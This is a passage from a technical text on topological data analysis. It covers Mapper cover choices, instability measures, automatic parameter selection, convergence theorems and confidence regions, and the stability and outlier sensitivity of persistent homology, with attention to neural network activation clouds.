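One remedy for uneven density is to give every interval about the same number of points, which makes intervals short where lens values are crowded and long where lens values are sparse. This prevents nearly empty intervals, but nodes no longer represent equal ranges of lens values. It also doesn't help when a dense group and a sparse group have the same lens values, because both still fall into the same intervals.

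Ruscitti and McInnes address that case by letting the width of an interval vary from point to point:

1. For each point, find its k nearest neighbours in the original space and measure how widely their lens values spread.
2. Smooth these spreads across nearby points. A large spread means that the points are sparse along the lens.
3. For each interval, include points from further outside its usual limits where the data are sparse.
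4. Cluster the resulting sets and join clusters that share points, as in standard Mapper.

In the experiment above, this cover gave a correct graph in 10 of 25 settings with DBSCAN and 19 of 25 with HDBSCAN. The improvement is large, but Ruscitti and McInnes designed the dataset to be difficult for standard Mapper, and they tested only one dataset of this kind. The analyst must also choose k, in addition to the number of intervals and the overlap. Ruscitti and McInnes suggest a k between 100 and 250 for datasets of 100,000 to a million points, and warn that a small k makes the result sensitive to small movements of the data.

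G-Mapper chooses the intervals from the data. Sen and colleagues describe it as refining the cover step by step, using normality tests and Gaussian mixtures. This removes a manual choice and adapts the cover to the distribution of lens values. But those values don't show whether the points in an interval form one piece or several. On the clock, for example, the left and right sides have the same heights. A normality test also detects smaller departures as the sample grows, so a larger sample may produce more intervals even if the shape of the cloud hasn't changed.

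### Measuring instability

None of these covers indicates whether the resulting graph would survive a new sample. Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019), in *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms*, proposed a number for this. They label each point with the set of clusters that contain it, so a point in two overlapping intervals has two labels. To compare two Mapper results with the same cover, they pair up the clusters within each interval so that as few points as possible disagree, and then compute

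distance = points whose labels still differ / all points compared.

The instability is the expected distance between results from two independent samples of the same size, and it lies between 0 and 1. Because it is computed by counting points, a change to a large cluster affects it more than a change to a small one.

When only one dataset is available, Belchí and colleagues estimate the instability from subsamples. They divide the data into k equal parts, leave out each part in turn, and run Mapper on the rest. They then compare every pair of results on the points that both contain, and average the distances. Their formula divides the sum by k(k + 1)/2, although there are only k(k − 1)/2 distinct pairs. If an analyst sums over distinct pairs and uses this formula with k = 10, the estimate is 18% too low. This does not affect comparisons between settings that use the same k.

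They tried the measure on 5,000 noisy points from two concentric circles, with 17 intervals, an overlap of 35% and a DBSCAN-type rule whose distance they varied. The instability changed together with the structure of the graph:

| Clustering distance | Instability | Change in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 to 0.09 | falls | small spurious components disappear |
| just above 0.1 | spikes | the inner circle loses detail |
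| about 0.32 | spikes | the inner circle disappears as a loop |
| about 0.45 | rises strongly | the two circles begin to merge |

In a second experiment, with 1,000 points, they varied the number of intervals from 2 to 22 and the overlap from 2.5% to 50%. Ridges of high instability separated regions in which the graphs had similar structure. One ridge, between about 7 and 13 intervals, corresponded to the inner circle changing from a cluster into a loop when the number of intervals was odd. Another, between 14 and 20, corresponded to the inner circle becoming better defined when the number was even. Instability was also high when there were many intervals and the overlap was small, because pieces of the outer circle joined differently from one subsample to the next.

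An analyst can use such a map to avoid settings near a ridge, where a slightly different sample may give a different structure. Belchí and colleagues suggest local minima as candidates for reliable graphs and recommend examining the whole range of settings. But a graph with low instability can still be wrong. In the second experiment, the graphs below the ridge showed the inner circle as a cluster without a loop, so an analyst who picked a low-instability setting there would have missed the loop.

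The measure can also fail to detect a change in the number of loops, because it compares the labels of points. Removing 2 o'clock breaks the clock ring but leaves the labels of the other eleven points unchanged, so the distance between the two results is 0. Removing 3 o'clock also breaks the ring, and changes the label of only one of the remaining points. A claim about a loop therefore needs both low instability and a direct check on the loop, such as the bootstrap variation of the cycle rank.

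### Why the most stable graph may be useless

Choosing the cover and the clustering rule requires a criterion besides low instability. A single interval with a clustering distance larger than the diameter of the point cloud gives every point the same label in every sample, so the instability is 0, but the graph is one node whatever the data look like.

The estimated instability is also 0 when the clustering distance is smaller than the gap between any two points. Every point then forms its own cluster in every subsample, so the graph consists of single-point nodes, and the clusterings of any two subsamples match on the points they share. Minimising the estimate over a wide enough range of clustering distances could therefore lead to a graph with one node or with thousands.

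The objection also applies to less extreme settings. Belchí and colleagues ran Mapper on samples from a single two-dimensional Gaussian, with K-means set to two clusters in every interval. A Gaussian has no subgroups, so the clustering rule alone produced the split. Yet the instability fell as the sample grew from 200 to 51,200 points. They also proved that, under certain conditions, instability tends to zero as the sample grows. One condition is that each interval has a unique best clustering. Many different settings may therefore look stable on a very large activation cloud, in which case stability will not help to choose among them.

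The most stable setting can produce a wrong graph. Sen and colleagues got their best stability score on the Swiss roll with 12 intervals and an overlap of 0.7, but the resulting graph preserved neither the topology nor the shape of the roll. This setting lies outside the grid they describe for their stability map, so it is unclear how they scored it. An overlap of 0.7 also places most points in three or more intervals, which fills the graph with triangles.

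Belchí and colleagues look for settings at which the graph becomes more complex while the instability rises only a little, rather than simply choosing the settings with the lowest instability. They treat this pattern as a sign that the added structure is in the data. This approach excludes the one-node graph because the analyst is looking for as much detail as the data can support. It still cannot detect a stable artifact such as the split Gaussian. To detect one, the analyst has to run the same procedure on data without the claimed structure.

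### Grid searches and ensembles

Several tools choose settings automatically, most of them based on stability or cluster quality. Like the work of Xenopoulos and colleagues, *Mountaineer* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods by running Mapper on their feature scores, with the predicted probability as the lens. It sets the overlap to 0.4, following the convergence theory of Carrière, Michel and Oudot, and then chooses the other settings from the data.

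The method sets the clustering distance to the average Hausdorff distance between subsamples and the full cloud. This adapts to the spacing of the points, but one outlier can dominate the average. Suppose one point lies 10 units from all the others, and each subsample contains half the points. About half of the subsamples omit the outlier, and each of these has a Hausdorff distance of at least 10. The average is then at least about 5, which could be large enough to merge all the other points.

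To choose the resolution, Mountaineer compares the original graph with graphs built from bootstrap resamples, which are datasets drawn from the original points with replacement. It picks the resolution with the smallest bottleneck distances between the graphs' persistence diagrams, which record the lens values at which branches and loops begin and end. Unlike the instability measure of Belchí and colleagues, this comparison can detect a lost loop. But a graph with a single node is just as stable under this criterion, so the result depends on the lowest resolution the analyst includes in the search.

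Solunke and colleagues applied the program to a neural network that predicts whether credit applicants will repay, trained on 80% of a dataset of 9,871 applications. Five of seven explanation methods produced graphs shaped like a line, one produced a graph with a single loop, and one produced a graph with three. In both graphs with loops, the two sides of each loop differed in how recently the applicant had made a credit inquiry. This suggests that the loops separate meaningfully different applications. The results are weaker evidence that one explanation method produces more loops than another, because the number of loops may depend on the resolution. Plotting each method's cycle rank over the same range of resolutions would show whether the difference persists.

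According to Sen and colleagues, D-Mapper's score adds the silhouette coefficient to a measure of how many topological features stand out from noise, using a bootstrap to estimate the noise level. Its results showed that a graph can have good clusters without preserving the topology. Including topology in the score is an improvement, but the analyst must still decide how to weight the two parts.

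Ensemble methods combine many graphs instead of choosing one. Sen and colleagues tested a version that varies the number of intervals by up to two in either direction and the overlap from 20% to 40%. It keeps the ten results with the highest silhouette coefficients and clusters their nodes into a combined graph. This mostly prevented fragmentation on the Swiss roll, where the standard deviation of the number of components across resolutions fell from 2.33 to 0.43.

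The ensemble did not correct the loop count. Its cycle rank on the Swiss roll settled at about 27, when the correct value is 1. On the noisy circle it exceeded 40, although conventional Mapper's count had not varied. Sen and colleagues attribute these high counts to the way the method merges nodes, which produces a dense mesh of triangles. Averaging over settings can thus make one property of the graph less volatile while biasing another.

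### When the settings can produce any graph

Ruscitti and McInnes cite a 2024 result by Alvarado and colleagues that every graph is a Mapper graph for some lens and some cover. The lens is of Morse type, which roughly means a continuous function whose level sets change structure at only finitely many values. The lens and cover can depend on the desired graph. Topaz cites a stronger version, that an analyst can obtain every graph from one fixed dataset, but the result that Ruscitti and McInnes cite does not by itself imply this.

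A short construction shows that the stronger version holds under one set of conditions. It starts with any graph with V nodes and E edges, and any dataset with at least V + E points.

1. Number the nodes and edges of the graph from 1 to V + E. Assign each data point to one of these numbers, so that every number has at least one point. The assigned number is the lens value.
2. For each node, form one set of the cover. It contains a small interval around the node's own number and a small interval around the number of each edge attached to it.
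3. Use single linkage with a distance larger than the whole cloud, so that every set of the cover gives exactly one cluster.

Two clusters share a data point exactly when an edge joins the corresponding nodes, so Mapper returns the chosen graph. Twelve random points are enough to produce a ring of six nodes. The positions of the points don't affect the graph, because the lens does not depend on them and the clustering distance merges all the points in each cover set into one cluster.

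The construction requires an arbitrary lens and cover sets made of several separate intervals, and ordinary practice allows neither. With one lens, regular intervals and an overlap below 50%, edges can join only clusters from neighbouring intervals. Every loop must then have an even number of nodes, so a triangle cannot appear. If the analyst also fixes the lens in advance and uses a clustering distance that reflects the spacing of the points, far fewer graphs are possible. The "any graph" result shows that a graph's shape gains no support from the mere existence of settings that produce it, but given these restrictions, it is not a reason to dismiss all Mapper graphs.

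Analysts can still produce a wide range of graphs from the same data. The Swiss roll gave cycle ranks from 1 to 28 when only the number of intervals changed. An analyst who tries five resolutions, five overlaps, three clustering distances and four lenses has 300 graphs to choose from. If a paper shows only one graph with a loop, readers cannot tell whether the loop appeared in 290 of the graphs or in three. The paper should state which settings the analyst tried and how they chose the final ones, and give the number of components and the cycle rank for every combination.

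## What Mapper's convergence theorems guarantee

One dataset can produce many Mapper graphs, and the analyst does not know the Reeb graph they approximate. Several theorems bound how far a Mapper graph can be from that Reeb graph. The bounds hold only if the shape, the sample and the settings meet certain conditions, and activation clouds are likely to violate several of them.

### A graph as a list of branches and loops

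Most of these theorems compare graphs through extended persistence, which turns a graph with a lens value at every point into a list of features. If the graph is drawn with the lens value as height, ordinary persistence sweeps upward and records when connected pieces appear and merge. It detects a branch that hangs down, because the tip appears as a separate piece before it joins the rest. It misses an upward branch, which grows out of a piece that already exists. Extended persistence adds a downward sweep, which detects upward branches and gives every loop an upper and a lower end.

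Carrière and Oudot describe the result as a list of trunks (one per connected component), downward branches, upward branches and holes (the graph's loops). Each feature has a span, the range of lens values it covers. The upright torus from the discussion of lenses has a trunk from -3 to 3, a loop from -1 to 1 and no branches.

The bottleneck distance compares two such lists the way it compares persistence diagrams, but matches only features of the same kind. An unmatched feature counts as a difference of half its span. If two graphs are less than 1 apart, every loop with a span of 2 or more in one has a counterpart in the other.

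The list does not record how the features fit together. Suppose a graph has a stem from height 0 to 2, which splits into one arm that reaches 10 and another that reaches 8. A loop from 4 to 6 could sit on either arm. The two possible graphs differ, but they have the same trunk, the same upward branch and the same loop, so the bottleneck distance between them is 0. If one arm held dog images and the other cat images, a theorem stated in this distance could not establish which arm contains the loop.

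### Which features a cover keeps

Carrière and Oudot first consider a continuous shape, with no sampling, and a cover in which at most two intervals overlap anywhere. They prove that the Mapper graph's features are a subset of the Reeb graph's, and identify the missing ones:

- A loop disappears if its span fits inside two neighbouring intervals taken together.
- A downward branch disappears unless its span crosses the upper end of an interval.
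- An upward branch disappears unless its span crosses the lower end of an interval.
- Trunks always remain.

For intervals of length r and overlap g, two neighbours together cover a length of (2 − g)r. Loops with a longer span always appear in the Mapper graph, and loops with a span below r never do. Between these values, whether a loop appears depends on where the intervals start. With an overlap of 40%, the torus's loop, which has span 2, always appears if r is below 1.25 and never appears if r is above 2. Since a missing loop contributes half its span to the bottleneck distance between the Mapper graph and the Reeb graph, that distance is at most r.

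Carrière and Oudot also define a variant, the MultiNerve Mapper, which draws a separate edge for each connected piece of the overlap between two clusters. It loses a loop only if the loop's span fits inside a single interval. On the twelve clock points, the intervals [-1, 0.2] and [-0.2, 1] contain one cluster each, and the two clusters share the points at 3 and 9 o'clock. Ordinary Mapper draws one edge between the clusters and loses the loop, while the MultiNerve Mapper keeps it by drawing two edges, because the shared points lie on opposite sides of the circle.

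A branch can appear in a Mapper graph however short it is. One with a span of 0.01 appears if it crosses the end of an interval, so an arbitrarily small change in the lens can add a branch to the graph, as Carrière and Oudot point out. The new branch exists in the Reeb graph of the changed lens, but a drawing shows it as a node like any other, even if its length is almost zero.

Loops are more robust. In the MultiNerve Mapper, a loop whose span is shorter than the overlap between neighbouring intervals fits inside one of them, so it cannot appear. Carrière and Oudot therefore describe a trade-off: small overlaps capture more of the Reeb graph's features, while large overlaps help prevent small perturbations from creating new loops.

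### From a continuous shape to a sample

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, extended this result to finite samples. They analyse one specific version of the algorithm:

1. Join every two data points whose distance is at most δ. This gives a neighbourhood graph.
2. Cover the range of the lens with intervals of equal length r (which they call the resolution) and an overlap g below 50%.
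3. In each interval, take the connected pieces of the neighbourhood graph as the clusters. This is single linkage with threshold δ.
4. Join clusters that share points, as usual.

The theorem assumes that every data point lies exactly on a smooth, bounded shape without sharp corners, and that the lens is of Morse type, with only finitely many structural changes. The settings must then meet three conditions:

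- *Reach:* δ is at most a quarter of the shape's reach and of its convexity radius.
- *Overlap:* the lens values of any two joined points differ by less than gr, the length of an overlap.
- *Spacing:* δ is at least four times the Hausdorff distance between the sample and the shape.

The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the shape. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, and two parallel sheets that lie 0.1 apart have a reach of at most 0.05. The reach condition therefore prevents the neighbourhood graph from joining separate parts of the shape. The convexity radius does something similar for distances measured along the shape. The spacing condition ensures that the sample has no large gaps. The overlap condition prevents an edge of the neighbourhood graph from spanning a whole overlap, which could disconnect the Mapper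 graph.

Under these conditions,

bottleneck distance between Mapper graph and Reeb graph ≤ r + 2ω(δ),

where ω(δ) is the most that the lens can change between two points of the shape at distance δ or less. The r comes from the intervals, as in the continuous case, and 2ω(δ) comes from replacing the shape with the neighbourhood graph. For a principal component or the norm, ω(δ) is at most δ, so the bound becomes r + 2δ.

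The clock does not meet the conditions. The reach condition caps δ at 0.25, but the midpoint of the arc between two neighboring hours is 0.261 from the nearest data point, so the spacing condition requires δ to be at least 1.04. The Mapper graph still had the right loop, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

With 51 evenly spaced points, both requirements can hold, but δ is about 0.25 and an overlap of 40% requires r to be about 0.62. The bound on the distance is then about 1.12. Removing the circle's loop produces a distance of only 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the loop appears. The guarantee requires 57 evenly spaced points. Random points leave larger gaps, and samples of about 500 are dense enough roughly 93% of the time.

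### Setting the parameters from the data

An analyst cannot check the spacing condition directly, because the shape is unknown. Carrière and colleagues estimate the spacing by comparing the cloud with a part of itself. They fix g between 1/3 and 1/2 and then proceed as follows:

1. Draw a subsample of n/(log n)^(1+β) points, where n is the size of the cloud and β is a small positive number. For 300,000 points and β close to 0, this is about 23,800 points.
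2. Set δ to the Hausdorff distance between the subsample and the full cloud. In their experiments, they averaged this distance over 100 subsamples.
3. Find the largest difference in lens value between any two points within distance δ of each other.
4. Set r slightly above this difference divided by g, so that the overlap condition holds.

If the lens is estimated from the data, as a principal component is, step 4 also uses a known limit on how fast the true lens can change, and the error in estimating the lens adds to the bound. For principal components, this error shrinks like 1/√n and does not slow convergence if the shape has at least two dimensions.

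The procedure replaces a search through many settings with a single choice, which removes one source of selective reporting. It satisfies the overlap condition by construction but doesn't check the reach condition, and it satisfies the spacing condition only for large samples. Gaps in the subsample are larger than gaps in the full cloud by a factor of roughly (log n)^(1/b) for a shape of dimension b, and the theorem requires a factor of 4. By a leading-order estimate with β close to 0, reaching that factor takes a few hundred points for a curve, more than 100 million for a surface, and more than any dataset could hold in dimension 10. Carrière and colleagues call these settings rules of thumb. In most practical cases, the theorem is a reason to choose the settings but doesn't guarantee the resulting graph.

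*Mountaineer* uses this theory only to choose its overlap. Its intervals can therefore be too short to meet the overlap condition, and the bound does not apply when they are.

### How the error depends on dimension

To obtain a convergence rate, Carrière and colleagues assume that the n points are independent and that no part of the shape is too thinly populated, meaning that any ball of radius t centred on a point of the shape contains at least a fraction a·t^b of the probability, for some constants a and b. For points spread evenly round a circle of radius 1, this holds with a = 1/π and b = 1. They describe b as roughly the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move along the shape, although they formally require it to be at least the dimension of the surrounding space. The figures below use the intrinsic dimension for b, which gives the faster rate.

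For a lens that changes no faster than distance, and if a and b are known, the expected bottleneck distance shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

(log n / n)^(1/b).

Choosing the settings from the data adds only further logarithmic factors. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes 2^b times as much data:

| Intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error from ten times the data |
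|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 90% |
| 2 | 4 times | 68% |
| 5 | 32 times | 37% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11% |

The logarithm makes this somewhat worse. At dimension 10, an analyst with 10,000 points needs about 1,900 times as many to halve the error.

Carrière and colleagues also prove that, for such lenses, every estimator of the Reeb graph has a worst-case error of at least a constant times (1/n)^(1/b). Mapper is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, but in high dimension even the optimal method converges very slowly. A particular cloud may be easier than the worst case, but the theorem gives no way to tell whether it is.

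### Confidence regions for loops and branches

A convergence rate describes how the error shrinks but not how large it is for a given point cloud. To bound the error for a given cloud, Carrière and colleagues construct confidence regions. They look for a number η that the bottleneck distance between the Mapper graph and the Reeb graph exceeds with probability at most, say, 15%. A feature with a span above 2η then has a counterpart in the Reeb graph with 85% confidence. On a plot of the extended persistence diagram, a feature meets this threshold if a square of side 2η centered on it doesn't touch the diagonal.

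One way to find η is to estimate the gaps in the sample from subsamples and put those estimates into the theorem. The resulting regions are valid for large samples but very wide. For a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface, Carrière and colleagues report that the squares were still very large with 10 million points. Their other datasets were too small for this method to give useful results.

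They therefore used a bootstrap, rebuilding the graph from each resample and taking η from the distances between the new graphs and the original. The squares become much smaller, but nobody had proved that the method is valid for Mapper, and Carrière and colleagues left the question open. With 100 resamples and 85% confidence, they obtained these results:

| Data | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
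| Surface of an ant | 4,706 | small, nearly horizontal branches not significant |
| Diabetes study, 5 measurements per patient | 145 | two branches significant |
| Photographs of a duck from different angles, 16,384 pixels each | 72 | loop found, but not significant |

The duck dataset, like an activation study, has few points in a space of many dimensions. Its photographs form a loop by design, and Mapper found that loop using the first principal component as the lens, but the confidence region could not distinguish it from an artifact. A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that a loop is absent.

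*Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (Pegoraro, Conforti and Carrière, 2026) replaces the bottleneck distance with the interleaving distance. This distance is zero only when two Reeb graphs are the same, so it distinguishes graphs that differ only in which arm of a fork carries a loop. It is defined using smoothing, which blurs a graph along the lens. Smoothing by ε raises the lower end of each loop by ε, lowers the upper end by ε, and removes loops with a span of 2ε or less. Two graphs lie within interleaving distance ε if each maps consistently into the ε-smoothed version of the other.

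Pegoraro and colleagues build their estimate from the neighbourhood graph and use Mapper only to simplify it for display, which adds at most one interval length to the distance. If the confidence radius is ε, loops in the estimate with a span above 4ε and branches longer than 2ε must correspond to real ones. They report that their confidence regions remain informative at sample sizes where the earlier ones were too wide. The regions require a sample that covers the shape closely and, if the analyst uses straight-line distances, a shape with positive reach. The new distance is also infinite between graphs with different numbers of components, so one isolated outlier can make the estimate infinitely far from the truth.

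### Why samples can still produce false loops

Mapper adds no loops to a continuous shape, but it produced false loops on samples from a filled square and a Swiss roll. On a sample, Mapper uses only the neighbourhood graph. When the sample has a gap, that graph can have a hole that the shape lacks, and Mapper may reproduce the hole correctly. In the staggered grid, the missing centre of the square was 1.41 from the nearest data point, so the spacing condition required δ to be at least 5.66, but the example used 1.5.

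The Swiss roll dataset of Sen and colleagues also has too few points for the theorem to apply. The roll's turns lie about 6.3 units apart, so the reach is at most 3.1 and δ is at most 0.79. Every point of the sheet would then have to lie within 0.2 of a data point. That would take more than 10,000 points even if they were placed perfectly, and the dataset has about 2,100. The sharp corners of the sheet's rectangular hole also reduce the reach to zero, so strictly the theorem does not apply to this shape at any sample size.

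Small false loops can appear even when all the conditions hold, because the theorem allows each graph to have unmatched features with spans up to twice the bound. With g = 0.4, r = 2.5δ and a lens that changes no faster than distance, the bound r + 2δ equals 1.8r, so a loop in the Mapper graph is certain to be real only if its span exceeds 3.6r. The midpoints of neighbouring intervals are 0.6r apart, so such a loop must stretch across at least eight intervals. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a loop covering only three or four intervals is real.

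### Results for other versions of Mapper

Other theorems apply to methods that track features across a range of settings instead of comparing one graph with the Reeb graph. Dey, Mémoli and Wang introduced one such method, multiscale Mapper. Carrière and Oudot describe it as building Mapper over a hierarchy of covers and recording in a persistence diagram how long each feature lasts. This diagram is stable but hard to relate to any single Mapper graph.

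Bungula and Darcy's result for DBSCAN varies the interval size and the clustering distance together. Single linkage shows why both must grow. Suppose every point moves by at most δ, and the lens values of any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. Two points that were ε apart are now at most ε + 2δ apart, and each lens value has shifted by at most δ. Widening every interval by δ at both ends and raising the clustering distance by 2δ therefore places each old cluster inside a new one, so features can be followed from the old settings to the new. When DBSCAN requires three or more points for a core point, this nesting can fail, because a point on the edge of two clusters is assigned to only one of them and may switch to the other.

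Ball Mapper's bound has a similar form. It compares radius ε with radius 3ε even when the two point clouds are identical, partly because the algorithm can choose different ball centres for the same data.

### What the theorems leave out

No theorem guarantees that Mapper will produce the same graph after a small change in the data. The bounds limit the length of the spans of new or missing features but not the number of such features, so the cycle rank can change a great deal while the bottleneck distance stays small.

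The theorems also take the lens as given, so they offer no protection against one that hides a loop.

The bound of Carrière and colleagues applies only to Mapper graphs built with a single lens, an overlap below 50% and clusters from one neighbourhood graph. They note that other clustering methods are possible but harder to analyse. The bound therefore does not cover results obtained with HDBSCAN, K-means or two lenses. Even when a branch exists in the Reeb graph, none of these theorems shows that the network learned or uses it.

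### Which assumptions an activation cloud breaks

The theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth shape, which is doubtful for activations. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can put creases in a smooth surface. A surface with a crease has reach zero, so no positive δ meets the reach condition. A thin Y-shaped curve also has reach zero because of the sharp junction at its fork. The theorem therefore excludes an activation cloud that splits into thin strands, although a smooth surface can have a forked Reeb graph, as the surface of a human body does.

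Noise that moves points off the shape is a more serious problem. If 300,000 points lie on a ring of radius 5 and independent noise with standard deviation 1 is added in each of 510 further dimensions, the ring dominates the first two principal components, and a plot of them would show it clearly. But a typical point is then 22.6 units from the ring, and the reach condition caps δ at 1.25.

The automatic procedure sets δ at about 31 for this cloud, because even neighbours on the ring are usually that far apart in the full space. Some points on opposite sides of the ring lie within that distance too. If the lens is the position along one diameter, the procedure therefore sets r at about 25, although the lens values span only 10. One interval contains every point, and the Mapper graph is a single node. Carrière and colleagues acknowledge that Mapper is sensitive to noise and outliers, and they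 removed noisy points before analysing one of their datasets.

The density assumption excludes distributions with long tails, such as that of the norms in InceptionV1, because the probability near an extreme point can be arbitrarily small. Rare inputs cause a milder version of the problem. If a bridge between two groups has a hundredth of the density elsewhere, the error there is as large as it would be with a sample a hundred times smaller.

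An analyst who doesn't know the dimension can still run the automatic procedure but can't judge the result. The convergence rate holds only when n is large enough, and how large depends on the dimension, the reach and the density, none of which the analyst knows. A sample of 300,000 points might describe a 2-dimensional shape well, but at dimension 20, using ten times as many points would reduce the error by only about a tenth.

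The theorem also requires independent points. Sampling one random position per image nearly satisfies this, but using every token of a text does not, because the tokens share a topic, an author and much of their context. Suppose 1,000 prompts supply 300 tokens each. If the tokens of each prompt lie close together, the 300,000 vectors cover the shape little better than 1,000 would. Using 300,000 as the sample size in the convergence rate then understates the error by a factor of up to 17 at dimension 2 and 1.8 at dimension 10, ignoring logarithms. The confidence regions also treat each vector as an independent draw, so they will be too narrow if only the prompts are independent.

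## Choosing the metric, the sample and the summary for persistent homology

Persistent homology needs no lens, cover or clustering rule, and its main stability theorem doesn't require the smoothness and noise conditions that limit Mapper's. The analyst still has to choose a distance, a set of points and a way to turn the persistence diagram into numbers. The theorem covers only some of the problems these choices can cause.

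### The stability theorem

For Vietoris-Rips diagrams, in H0, H1 and every higher dimension,

bottleneck distance between the diagrams ≤ 2 × Hausdorff distance between the clouds.

The factor of 2 applies to the distance scale. On the radius scale it becomes 1. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give a short proof. For two clouds at Hausdorff distance δ, it works like this:

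1. Pair every point of each cloud with a point of the other cloud at most δ away.
2. If two points lie a apart, their partners lie at most a + 2δ apart.
3. Every edge or triangle present in one complex at scale a therefore has a counterpart in the other by scale a + 2δ, and the same holds in the opposite direction.
4. Births and deaths can therefore shift by at most 2δ, and only features with a lifetime of 4δ or less can appear or vanish.

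Chazal and colleagues use the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which compares the distances inside each cloud and ignores where the clouds lie. It is never larger than the Hausdorff distance, so their version implies the one above. The constant 2 cannot be made smaller, because when the square with side 1 grew to side 1.1, its corners moved by 0.071 and its loop's death moved by exactly twice as much, 0.141.

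The theorem is most useful for choosing a subsample. A cloud of 300,000 vectors has 45 billion pairs and about 4.5 quadrillion possible triangles, so analysts usually compute the diagram from a small part of it. They can measure the Hausdorff distance δ between that part and the full cloud, and any loop in the subsample with persistence greater than 4δ has a counterpart in the full cloud. Farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen, keeps δ small but picks outliers early. A random subsample usually omits outliers but has a larger δ.

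### Stable diagrams can be wrong

The theorem limits how much a diagram changes when points move, but it does not establish that the original diagram was correct. In the staggered grid with a missing centre, twelve points sampled from a filled square form a loop with birth 1.41 and death 2.83, although the square has no hole. If every point moves by up to 0.1, the birth and death each shift by at most 0.2, so the false loop still has a lifetime of at least 1.01.

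A trefoil knot is one closed curve, so its persistence diagram should have one prominent loop. In *Intrinsic persistent homology via density-based metric learning* (2020), 1,500 noisy points from the knot gave four prominent loops under Euclidean distance, because separate strands pass close together. Adding ten outliers did not change the number.

Even a perfect sample can produce features that the shape lacks. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, worked out the complex built from every point of a circle, at every scale. It has a single loop until the scale reaches a third of the circumference, which for radius 1 is a straight-line distance of 1.73. Just above that scale, the complex has the topology of a three-dimensional sphere, so the diagram contains a three-dimensional hole that the circle lacks.

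### One point in the middle of a circle

On a densely sampled circle of radius 1, the loop is born near scale 0 and dies near 1.73. Adding one point at the centre makes the loop die at scale 1, because the new point then connects to every point on the circle and the triangles between it and neighbouring points fill in. This shortens the loop's lifetime by 42%. On the twelve clock points, where the loop is born at 0.518, adding the centre point shortens the lifetime from 1.21 to 0.48.

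The theorem still holds. The Hausdorff distance between the two clouds is 1, so the theorem allows a shift of up to 2, and the loop's death moved by only 0.73. Removing the loop would have produced a bottleneck distance of about 0.87, also within that limit.

An outlier's position matters more than its distance from the other points. A stray vector 100 units from the centre of the circle makes the Hausdorff distance 99 but leaves H1 unchanged, adding only a component to H0 that survives until scale 99. In *DTM-based Filtrations*, Anai, Chazal and colleagues (2018) describe Vietoris-Rips diagrams as very sensitive to outliers despite their strong stability properties. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) added noise to a circle and found that in two dimensions some points landed in the middle and filled the loop early,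 whereas in many dimensions the damage comes from all distances becoming similar.

### Using density to discount outliers

The distance-to-measure, or DTM, replaces the distance to the nearest data point with an average over the k nearest. If d₁ to d_k are the distances from a location x to those points, then

DTM(x) = √((d₁² + … + d_k²) / k).

With k = 1, the DTM is the ordinary distance. The analyst raises a threshold and tracks the topology of the region where the DTM is below it.

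Suppose 1,000 points lie on the unit circle. With k = 1, this region consists of equal balls around the data points, and the loop dies at radius 1, when the balls reach the centre. If we add a point at the centre, the loop dies at radius 0.5, because the new point's ball meets the others halfway. With k = 10, the centre's ten nearest data points are the added point, at distance 0, and nine points on the circle, at distance 1. Its DTM is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.95, and the loop survives until that value, so the outlier shortens the loop's life by about 5% instead of half.

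A bound given by Chazal and Michel explains the improvement. It depends on how much of the data moves and how far, and it implies that moving a single point by a distance D changes the DTM by at most D/√k anywhere. Ten stray points at the centre would still bring the DTM there back to 0. A larger k guards against such groups but blurs real structure made of fewer than k points, such as a rare concept with eight examples. The general definition of the DTM also has an exponent, which is 2 in the formula above.

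Other methods use density to preserve small features. *Detection of Small Holes by the Scale-Invariant Robust Density-Aware Distance (RDAD) Filtration* (Siu, Samorodnitsky and colleagues, 2022) slows the growth of balls in crowded regions, so that small holes there last longer. One test used 400 points around a small square and 100 around a large one. In the ordinary persistence diagram, the small square's loop was close to the diagonal and looked like noise. The new method made the loop last longer. The method requires two neighbour counts, one for the DTM and one for estimating density. Its implementation evaluates the function on a grid, which is not feasible in hundreds of dimensions.

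The Fermat distance, which shortens paths through dense regions, recovered the trefoil's single loop with the outliers present. It too has a parameter, an exponent that sets how strongly density affects the distance.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance depends on both the length and direction of activation vectors, while cosine distance depends only on direction. When the clock circle moves 2 units up, its Euclidean diagram stays the same, but its cosine diagram loses the loop. Seen from the origin, all twelve points lie within 30 degrees of vertical, so their directions form a short arc. The points at 12 o'clock and 6 o'clock lie in the same direction, so the cosine distance between them is 0. Centring the cloud restores the loop in the cosine diagram, whereas centring the same circle removed the loop from the Mapper graph when the norm was the lens.

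Cosine distance also changes how lifetimes compare. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the squared straight-line distance. Edges appear in the same order under both, so the features are the same, but their lifetimes can change rank:

| Feature | Straight-line scale | Lifetime | Cosine scale | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.245 | 0.225 |
| B | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.48 |

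An analyst who keeps only the longest-lived loop would choose A on one scale and B on the other. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric, and the stability theorem assumes one. The angle between the vectors satisfies the inequality and keeps the edges in the same order.

Cosine similarity discards the length of activation vectors, which may carry information in some models but not in others. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used movements of a language model's hidden states to predict whether its answer was correct. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity made the prediction much weaker on the Qwen3 models, in one version often worse than chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine scores could match or beat the Euclidean ones. The study did not compute persistence diagrams,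 but its results are a reason to try both distances on activations and report any disagreement.

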